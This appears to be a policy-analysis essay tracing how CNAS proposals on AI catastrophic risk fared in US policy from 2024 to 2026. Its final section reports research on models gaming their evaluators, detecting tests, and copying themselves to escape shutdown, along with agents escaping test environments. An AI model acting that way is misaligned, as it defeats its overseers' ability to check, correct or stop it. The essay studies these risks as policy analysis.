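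Where the plan is specific, it is often closer to the responses from IFP and Anthropic than to CNAS's. Federal agencies can exempt whole categories of project from detailed environmental review, and a 2023 law lets them adopt exemptions that other agencies have already issued. IFP suggested that agencies use this law to speed up data centres, and the plan includes the same suggestion. Anthropic wanted AI companies and intelligence agencies to exchange warnings about threats through something like the information-sharing centres that banks and power companies use. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security would set up such a centre for AI, although the centre would serve critical infrastructure in general.

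The location checks are also closer to IFP's proposals than to CNAS's March response, whose summary does not mention them. IFP calculated that smugglers could get around 100,000 chips by setting up 60 shell companies, each using the Diffusion Framework's exemption for up to about 1,700 chips. It proposed a much lower limit for buyers in smuggling hotspots, who could buy up to 1,700 only if the chips had features such as geolocation. Grunewald and Fist also recommended location checks in their June paper for CNAS, but Fist is affiliated with both think tanks, so it is hard to say which deserves the credit.

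Only about half of IFP's 12 proposals appear in the plan in any form, compared with 12 of the CNAS authors' 17. But IFP's proposals were much more detailed, which made them harder to match. Officials ignored its suggestions of cash prizes for open-source models and a large programme to prove mathematically that important software has no bugs. IFP and Anthropic also wanted the government to stop sales of the H20 to China, which it did only until July.

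Anthropic, unlike CNAS, claimed credit for parts of the plan. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the same day as the plan, stated that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" Anthropic's own response, citing permitting, federal use of AI and several other examples. CNAS could have said much the same about permitting and testing. Such claims are weak evidence of influence when several respondents can make them about the same measure.

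### The January paper

CNAS had developed its main ideas before OSTP asked for comments. *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025), the AI chapter of CNAS's *The First 100 Days*, appeared on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and 17 days before the request. A month later, Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025) made similar arguments in *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, published in Time magazine.

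To promote American AI, the paper recommended faster permits for power and data centres and more research on making AI safe and reliable. It forecast that within five years training one leading model would take about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Companies that could not get enough power at home were already looking at the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

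The paper's passage on energy cited an October 2024 IFP report by Fist and Arnab Datta, so at least part of the overlap between CNAS and IFP came from CNAS using IFP's work. The paper also acknowledged that Biden had opened federal sites to AI data centres six days earlier. The plan's inclusion of federal land therefore already had a precedent in government.

CNAS's submission called for better security at American AI data centres, since an adversary who steals a trained model gets the benefit of the chips without buying any. It also recommended comparable standards for foreign data centres that import large numbers of American chips, which CNAS hoped would be enforced through Biden's short-lived Diffusion Framework. The AI Action Plan still includes security requirements for exports, but it does not explain what they are.

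Two parts of the January paper are closer to the plan than the March summary is. CNAS wanted research on safe deployment to draw on the AI Safety Institute and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The plan puts DARPA in charge of research on understanding and controlling models, with help from CAISI, the institute's successor. CNAS also wanted the institute to concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI tasks that covered several of these threats.

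Neither match is strong evidence of CNAS's influence, because the two agencies were obvious choices. IFP had also proposed a national security mission for the institute and a large interpretability research programme that defence agencies could coordinate. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the institute and have it test for national security risks. But the January paper shows that CNAS authors had held these positions before the government indicated which proposals it would welcome.

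The plan did not adopt the paper's boldest proposal, which was to give the government explicit authority to keep the most dangerous future models away from adversaries. CNAS had wanted this to be a priority for the first 100 days. It also wanted developers of the most compute-intensive models to report on them. By March, the closest recommendation in its summary was that the government should have the "capability to protect highly sensitive capabilities, if they do materialize". CAISI tests models in partnership with their developers, and nothing in the plan allows it to block a release.

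CNAS and the administration wanted a similar result on state AI laws by different means. The January paper argued that a carefully limited federal system would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The plan includes no such system. It would have agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and they could limit that funding if the rules made it less effective. Chilukuri saw this as a way to get much of the effect of the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress had just rejected.

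### How CNAS experts annotated the plan

CNAS published its annotated copy of the plan with mostly favourable comments from nine researchers. Withers was glad officials recognised that defence and intelligence agencies need to push for models they can understand and control. Depp approved of agencies lending each other data scientists and engineers, since the government can rarely match private salaries.

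The criticisms mostly concerned the administration's actions outside the plan. Emily Kilcrease warned that tariffs could cancel out the benefits of faster permits by making data centres more expensive to build. Gertz wrote that the reversal on the H20 had left allies unsure what US export controls were meant to achieve. Kilcrease favoured offering allies rewards for joining those controls, such as faster licences, instead of relying on threats to restrict their companies.

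The researchers also thought some measures were too weak. Egan welcomed the government's help with security at AI companies, but thought it should cover data-centre owners too, and that mandatory requirements might eventually be necessary. Morgan Peirce called the measures on AI-related cyber incidents "welcome but insufficient". She wanted officials and companies to write and practise joint response plans, whereas the Action Plan mostly has them share information.

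Withers also saw a problem with the rule that the government should buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias". A model's leanings often come from its training data without anyone choosing them, and officials would have to distinguish these from deliberate bias. He gave the example of a model that advises on future weather, which needs some understanding of climate science.

One annotation points to a more likely case of influence than most of the 17 recommendations. The plan calls for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to regularly compare how far the United States and its rivals have adopted AI for national security. Chilukuri wrote in Lawfare in 2024 that the government had no standing way to make such comparisons across new technologies. The plan's comparison covers only AI adoption, which is narrower than what he wanted, and he did not claim that officials had read his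 article. But the idea is more specific than faster permits, and he published it before Trump returned to office.

### What the government had carried out by late 2026

The administration acted first on permitting, with an order Trump signed on the day the White House published the plan. According to the House Science Committee, the order told officials to identify and offer financial support for data-centre projects that need more than 100 megawatts or have $500 million from their main sponsor. Egan thought executive action was close to its limits, because lawsuits could still delay large energy projects for a long time. She cited Anthropic's estimate that the AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, about as much as 24 Hoover Dams can generate.

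The plan confirmed CAISI's existing role in testing. Withers wrote that it had been unclear whether the centre would survive under Trump, and he hoped the plan would help it attract talent. The centre survived but lacked a permanent leader in November 2026. Trump's June 2026 order left early government access to new models voluntary.

There is less evidence on research. In April 2025 the government asked for ideas for a new national AI research plan and said it would also draw on the responses submitted for the Action Plan (Federal Register, 2025). CNAS's March response could therefore inform the research plan too, and its *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) followed in June with a separate set of research priorities. In July officials promised in the Action Plan to make interpretability, control and robustness priorities in the new research plan. In January 2026 the House Science Committee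 still described that plan as something for OSTP to publish.

The committee did report new money for other research. The National Science Foundation was contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a set of open AI models for science. This was closer to IFP's advice than to anything in the CNAS summary. The foundation had also offered up to $100 million for a network of cloud laboratories. The plan had recommended investing in such laboratories but had not recommended that they screen their customers, so the government was paying for more of the facilities that the CNAS authors had wanted to make safer.

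Officials had promised to enforce gene synthesis screening instead of trusting laboratories to report on themselves. In its January account, the committee mentions no such enforcement, only a bill to support technical standards, which it had approved in both 2024 and 2025.

By December 2026, the Chip Security Act, which would tighten chip export controls, was close to passing, but the administration had also loosened those controls by approving sales of the H200 to China. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy followed the plan's recommendation that the military adopt AI faster.

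Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program on the day the plan was released. The program covers chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications for particular uses. Almost six months later, the House Science Committee used the future tense to describe the work of the departments involved.

Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported on a CNAS panel on Chinese AI held in June 2026. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, said China could offer other countries models, and often the infrastructure to run them, free or at a much lower price. She feared a "Huawei model on steroids", in which developing countries come to rely on Chinese systems that do not work with American ones. Chilukuri had hoped the export packages would prevent this. A package from several American companies, each expecting a profit, will struggle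 to compete with a free one unless the government subsidizes it.

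## How CNAS authors restated catastrophic risk for an AI-dominance agenda

In June 2024, CNAS published a report on AI catastrophes. When eight CNAS staff members wrote to the White House in March 2025, they opened with American AI dominance. Caleb Withers worked on both documents. Between the two, Donald Trump won the presidential election and revoked Biden's reporting rules for AI developers. Anyone who still wanted Washington to prepare for AI disasters now had to persuade officials who had promised to interfere less with the industry.

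### The 2024 baseline

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Withers, set out CNAS's earlier case. It defined catastrophes by the government response they require. An emergency needs a local response, a disaster needs a regional one, and a catastrophe needs the highest levels of the state, which at first can't manage it or manage it badly. A catastrophe also causes large losses of life or economic damage. Existential risks are larger still, because they would overwhelm every state and end in the collapse of civilisation or human extinction.

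CNAS authors' examples of possible catastrophes included AI-assisted biological weapons, financial meltdowns that start with AI trading, and accidental attacks by AI-enabled command systems. They set extinction aside because catastrophic risks were less speculative, closer in time, and often variants of dangers the government already prioritized. They were therefore presenting AI safety as a national security issue while Biden was still president.

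Drexel and Withers traced the danger to new capabilities, technical failures, the use of AI inside complex systems, and the conditions in which people develop it, such as competitive pressure and weak safety cultures. They thought AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China because the Communist Party was speeding up AI development, had a record of mismanaging crises, and censored information about accidents. Drexel and Hannah Kelley had made a similar argument in Foreign Affairs (2023).

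Even so, Drexel and Withers did not think the AI systems of 2024 had yet changed the risk of catastrophe much in any single field.

### A new vocabulary in Washington

Trump's return to office put the US AI Safety Institute in danger. By March 2025 the administration was reportedly planning to fire 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency. That month, Janet Egan and Cole Salvador wrote in Just Security that dismantling the institute would be a self-inflicted wound, "not only for safety, but for progress".

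The Commerce Department kept the institute and changed its name. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed institute, CAISI, would still test models, through voluntary agreements with developers, and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also try to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

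The statement directs CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from adversaries such as China. It does not mention loss of control, the risk that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that later campaigned for chip tracking, took the change calmly. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by MacKenzie, the group called CAISI the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

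CNAS also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of one of its AI projects. The project was called "AI Safety and Stability" in July 2024, when CNAS held a panel as part of it, described in *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security*. One of the speakers, Alexandra Seymour, later joined the Trump administration. The project's page is now titled *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* and still lists *Catalyzing Crisis* among its publications.

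### From preventing harm to protecting progress

Egan, Spencer Michaels and Withers made the new case in full in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which CNAS published in November 2025. The title is a response to Vice President JD Vance, who had said in Paris that February that too much regulation would mean "paralyzing" a very promising technology. The paper quotes Vance on its first page and Trump soon after.

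AI is vital to national security, but private companies build it and know most about it. Those companies have published safety frameworks, but none are binding, and they become harder to follow as dangerous capabilities become real. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it took three weeks to publish even a brief safety document. Openness can also hurt a company. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or the press, although rival models did the same in later tests. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government assess weapons risks because it could be held liable.

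The government knows about weapons and has the classified information needed to judge these dangers, but it can't see what the companies are building. Waiting for proof may mean acting too late, since defences take time to build and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, but regulating on speculation may hold American companies back while Chinese ones carry on. The government should improve its ability to spot risks, change policy quickly and respond to incidents, and put off most decisions about rules until it knows more.

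Egan and colleagues argue that an administration that wants AI dominance should care about catastrophic risk because good risk management allows progress to continue. A serious incident could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. Americans mostly supported new nuclear plants before those accidents and mostly opposed them afterwards, and the government approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Egan and colleagues estimate that a world running entirely on nuclear power would have had about 5,300 deaths from accidents and pollution in 2024, compared with 4.4 million if it ran on coal.

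| | *Catalyzing Crisis*, June 2024 | *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Catastrophes involving weapons, finance or military systems | "AI incidents", chiefly cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Main source of the problem | China's handling of AI and of accidents | American companies' incentives and the government's lack of information |
| Request to government | More testing, study of high-risk uses, resilience | A stronger CAISI, contingency plans, incident response |
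| Main reason | To prevent mass loss of life or economic damage | To protect US leadership from an incident and the backlash to it |

The backlash argument became the main one in 2025, but it had earlier been a supporting point. Drexel and Withers had mentioned in their introduction that understanding the risks could help the United States avoid incidents that might "hamstring development due to public backlash".

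The nuclear comparison supports Egan and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody and the containment worked as designed, so good engineering did not prevent the backlash. American utilities had also begun cancelling reactors before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Their aviation example is better, because clear federal safety rules helped persuade people to fly. But those rules are binding, and Egan and colleagues mostly do not propose binding rules for AI.

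The backlash argument also covers only some harms. It gives officials a good reason to worry about a sudden disaster that everyone can see and blame on AI, but much less reason to worry about damage that builds up slowly or that the public never traces to a model.

### The nine recommendations

In slightly shortened form, Egan and colleagues recommended that the government should:

1. make CAISI its lead agency on AI risks and fund it properly
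2. get more information from developers, by protecting whistleblowers and planning for mandatory testing and disclosure in case voluntary arrangements fail
3. set up a working group on AI and national security, led by the White House science office and the National Security Council
4. prepare plans for particular risk scenarios, so that officials know which legal powers they could use
5. report to Congress regularly, at first every quarter
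6. align its policies with those of allies
7. connect agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators through shared plans and exercises
8. create a board to investigate AI incidents
9. discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

The most precise request is for CAISI to receive $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for compute. At the time CAISI had perhaps $10 million to $20 million, while its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million. The request equals about 0.05% of private American investment in AI in 2024. It might still be too little to hire the best people, because it is based on salaries of $190,000, and OpenAI was offering up to $370,000 plus shares for work on evaluations.

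Two of the recommendations would give the government real power over companies. The investigation board could issue subpoenas. The Cyber Safety Review Board, on which it is based, had no such power and completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The fallback plan for mandatory testing would bar developers from releasing models with dual-use capabilities until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. This is close to a licensing requirement, although the recommendation was for officials to prepare the plan without using it yet.

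They suggested the Defense Production Act as one possible legal basis. Biden had used it for his reporting rules, and its main powers had lapsed in September 2025. They acknowledged the objection that Biden had stretched a wartime law to regulate companies in peacetime, but thought a narrower use might be easier to justify once the dangers were real.

The report also treats China differently than *Catalyzing Crisis* did. Egan and colleagues still see China as a rival and worry that it will set the world's AI rules if Washington does not, but they no longer describe it as the most likely place for a catastrophe to begin. They propose a semi-official dialogue with Beijing on incident response, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union both joined a convention on helping each other after nuclear accidents. They made this proposal even though an administration that saw China only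 as a competitor was not an obvious audience for it.

### What the authors kept, narrowed and dropped

The table traces the main proposals from the July 2023 response to the White House (by Fist, Depp and Withers) and from *Catalyzing Crisis* through CNAS's later work.

| Earlier proposal | Later version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests of frontier models (2024) | A larger CAISI that leads on AI risk (2025) | Kept |
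| Planning for AI catastrophes abroad, and more resilience (2024) | Scenario plans, exercises and an investigation board (2025) | Kept, as "incident response" |
| International measures against catastrophe (2024) | Talks on incidents with allies and adversaries (2025) | Kept |
| Risk assessments and evaluations before deployment (2023) | A plan to require tests if voluntary sharing fails (2025) | Narrowed |
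| Safety practices as a condition of government contracts (2023) | Stricter checks on models that security agencies buy (2026) | Narrowed |
| Study of AI in finance, nuclear command and other high-risk fields (2024) | Attention mostly to frontier models (2025) | Narrowed |
| A clear line between catastrophic and existential risk (2024) | None | Dropped |
| Licences for frontier models and a new regulator (2023) | None | Dropped |

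The five proposals in *Catalyzing Crisis* included neither the licences nor the regulator. The paper appeared in June 2024, before Trump won the election and while Biden's executive order was in force. Trump's victory therefore can't be the only reason CNAS authors stopped asking for them. The timing of the retreat from mandatory reporting fits the change of government better, because CNAS still wanted reports from developers in its January 2025 paper.

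CNAS authors became more worried about biological and cyber misuse while asking for less compulsion. In 2024 Drexel and Withers wrote that AI had not yet changed the risks much. In 2025 Egan and colleagues wrote that AI's dual-use risks were "no longer theoretical". They cited a test of practical problem-solving in virology on which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had beaten 43% in 2023. They also cited Microsoft researchers who used AI to redesign toxins such as ricin so that they evaded the screening software of companies that make DNA.

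### Tactics, conviction or new authors?

Some evidence supports the more charitable reading, that the CNAS authors chose wording that preserved testing and preparedness. CAISI survived, and the AI Action Plan backed both its testing and research on controlling models. An official who wanted to defend that work inside the Trump administration could use the backlash argument without disagreeing with the president. But IFP and Anthropic also wanted the government to keep CAISI, and nobody in the administration is known to have credited CNAS's wording, so CNAS's link to CAISI's survival is at most a shared idea.

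A harsher reading is that the authors gave up binding rules and made safety depend on winning a race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an academic paper from April 2025, makes a similar charge against much of the AI policy world. It argues that talk of an arms race with China serves to justify abandoning well-tested safety frameworks, which harms both safety and security. The works it cites there include a 2023 publication by Drexel and Kelley. If this is their *Foreign Affairs* article, the citation is odd, because the article called worries about an AI arms race "well worth the attention they are receiving, and more".

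The charge only partly fits the later CNAS work. Egan and colleagues wanted more safety measures than the United States had, and answered the charge in advance by writing that risk management "is not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". But their argument is weak because officials will accept it only as long as they believe that safety work helps the country stay ahead. If someone persuades officials that a particular test or delay would help China, the same reasoning becomes a case against it. An argument based on preventing deaths is less vulnerable to this problem.

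The authors may also have changed their minds. Withers helped write nearly all of these documents, so his views are the best test. In June 2023 he published "The Time to Regulate AI Is Now", which CNAS still lists among its work on AI, and the next month he co-signed the proposal for licences. By November 2025 he and his co-authors thought it was "not yet clear" what effective regulation would look like. They also noted that the country would have missed major breakthroughs if governments had followed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4.

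They cited the European Union as their main evidence against heavy regulation, but conceded that regulation alone does not decide who competes well. The EU's share of notable AI models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2% in 2024. Its AI Act only came into force in August 2024, so it can hardly have caused much of that fall, though older laws on data and digital markets may have contributed.

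It is not publicly known whether Withers became less keen on licences or just stopped expecting to get them, though the fallback plan for mandatory testing suggests the second. Staff changes are another possible explanation. Fist and Drexel had left CNAS, and Egan, a former Australian official, had become a lead author. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so a new author can drop an old proposal without anyone having changed their mind.

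### The 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity

The new approach got its first serious test in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, then floated licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CNAS authors had proposed roughly the same thing in 2023 but were no longer asking for it.

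In May CAISI announced new agreements that extended voluntary government testing before release to every major American frontier developer, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. The centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safety guardrails so that testers could see what the models could do. The day before the announcement, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a separate, mandatory review.

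People disagreed about model vetting along unexpected lines. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Janet Vestal Kelly of Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative advocacy group, called vetting "welcome news". Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that critics also accused the Trump administration of denouncing Biden's safety policies and then haphazardly recreating parts of them.

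Trump was due to sign an order in front of technology executives on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute. Michelle Nie of CNAS wrote in the center's annotated copy of the final text that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had reportedly stopped the signing by warning that burdensome rules would slow the country in its race with China. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the window for early government access from 90 days to 30. The episode clearly illustrates the weak point in the dominance argument, because supporters and opponents of testing both appealed to American leadership, and the opponents got a weaker order.

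The Federal Register text invites developers to give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release a model to other trusted partners, so a company that offered two days would still be within the framework. Another clause states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Several CNAS recommendations have a counterpart in the order, though usually a weaker or differently organised one. Egan and colleagues wanted AI companies to join a centre for sharing information about threats, and the order sets up a clearinghouse where these companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate to find and fix software flaws. They also wanted agencies to work together on AI and national security, and the order divides the framework among the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. They wanted CAISI to lead, but the order doesn't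 mention it and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered". The ideas the two share are common ones, and CSIS traces the order to Mythos, which moved the White House more in two months than the backlash argument had in the previous year.

CNAS researchers criticised the order more sharply than they had the Action Plan:

- Vivek Chilukuri thought that the voluntary arrangement could work for a time, but that leaving national security to the goodwill of a few companies "seems untenable, to put it mildly".
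- James Sanders noted that the order covers only cyber risks, not biological ones. It also applies only to models that a company plans to release, which could encourage companies to keep more of their use internal.
- Daniel Remler called CAISI's absence from the leadership "a mystery", and worried that putting an intelligence agency in charge would put off foreign buyers of American technology.
- Nie pointed out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has to carry out much of the order, had lost about a third of its staff since 2025 and faced a proposed cut of $707 million.

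Withers doubted that the framework was entirely voluntary. Developers knew that the government could pressure them in other ways, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to make its models available for "all lawful purposes".

Chilukuri's comment suggests that CNAS had not given up on binding rules. In November 2025 his colleagues had advised officials to prepare mandatory measures in case voluntary ones failed. Seven months later Chilukuri, the director of their programme, said that the voluntary approach could not last. The administration reacted to the same events in the opposite way, saying that its new framework should not be read as a step towards mandatory rules.

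Outside opinion ranged from mild approval to scorn. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) described "a small but meaningful shift". Matthew Ferren, in CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, thought the order was a good start that needed more robust policy behind it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration could hardly be trusted to oversee AI while gutting the agencies that would do the work. CSIS expected little practical change, because the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

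CSIS also noted that most Americans were sceptical of AI and wanted the federal government to regulate it, even if that meant somewhat less innovation. The backlash that Egan feared was therefore growing without an AI disaster like Chernobyl. So far it has led to hundreds of state bills and opposition to data centres, but no strict federal law.

Treating AI as a security problem raises a different worry, which applies to CNAS's approach as much as to the government's. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that AI poses real national security risks but warns that trusting the security framing blindly could leave frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside groups to share the power. Remler's preference for CAISI over the NSA is consistent with this, as are the reports to Congress that Egan and colleagues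 proposed, although they would have let parts of those reports stay secret.

### Loss of control disappears and comes back

CNAS authors treated loss of control differently from biological and cyber misuse. In 2024, Drexel and Withers listed it among the technical problems that could lead to catastrophe, alongside alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In 2025, Egan and colleagues named it in a list of possible consequences of advanced AI but said little else about it directly. They supported research on making models controllable, but none of their nine recommendations specifically addressed a model that resists its operators.

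The backlash argument may be partly responsible. Officials can picture a cyberattack or an epidemic, and the Commerce Department had asked CAISI to look at "demonstrable" risks. Loss of control was harder to demonstrate, and people associated it with the debate about extinction that CNAS authors had tried to avoid since 2024.

In March 2026, Withers returned to the subject in CNAS's *Off Target*, written with Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu. They too began by agreeing with the administration, calling its hurry to adopt military AI "appropriate". But they gave a new reason to care about alignment, arguing that armed forces can't make full use of a system they don't trust. As models became more capable, they argued, lack of trust would limit military use more than lack of ability.

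They explained how a model can learn the wrong goal without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts through a camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In another, an agent learned to find a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right. Making such a system more capable can make the problem worse, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

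Tests may not reveal the problem, since models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. On some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of detecting the test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. Withers and his co-authors therefore wanted security agencies to run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators and check whether their safeguards would catch it. They also wanted CAISI to study alignment, and agencies to buy models from at least two independent developers so that one model could help check another.

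These proposals would bind the government as a customer, not developers in general. They could also build on the defence act for 2026, which Congress had already passed. It requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing them before purchase. For an administration that dislikes regulation, this is probably a better argument than the one about backlash, because a commander has reason to care whether a model follows orders even if the public never hears about it. But it does less to protect people from models that the government doesn't buy.

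*Off Target* also warned that better hacking skills would make it more realistic for a model to copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could not shut it down. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos. There was a cyber incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) treated it as a failure to contain AI agents and blamed both the laboratories' security and the rules that govern them.

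The June order does little about this kind of failure because it deals with models that companies are about to release, and a model can escape from a laboratory long before then. IAPS's *After Mythos* warned more directly than Sanders had that companies' internal models are often their most capable and may pose greater risks of loss of control and sabotage. It recommended that CAISI negotiate agreements to test these models.

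By the autumn CNAS was using the older language again. The subtitle of *Sovereign Agents* is "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control", and Euronews brought the term "sovereign agents" to a general audience on 4 November with *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). Funding may have made the return easier, since Coefficient Giving, which has long worried about advanced AI, paid for *Off Target*, whereas *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* received money from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give. A simpler explanation is that AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026, after which an author no longer had to present loss of control as a threat to American leadership for officials to take it seriously.
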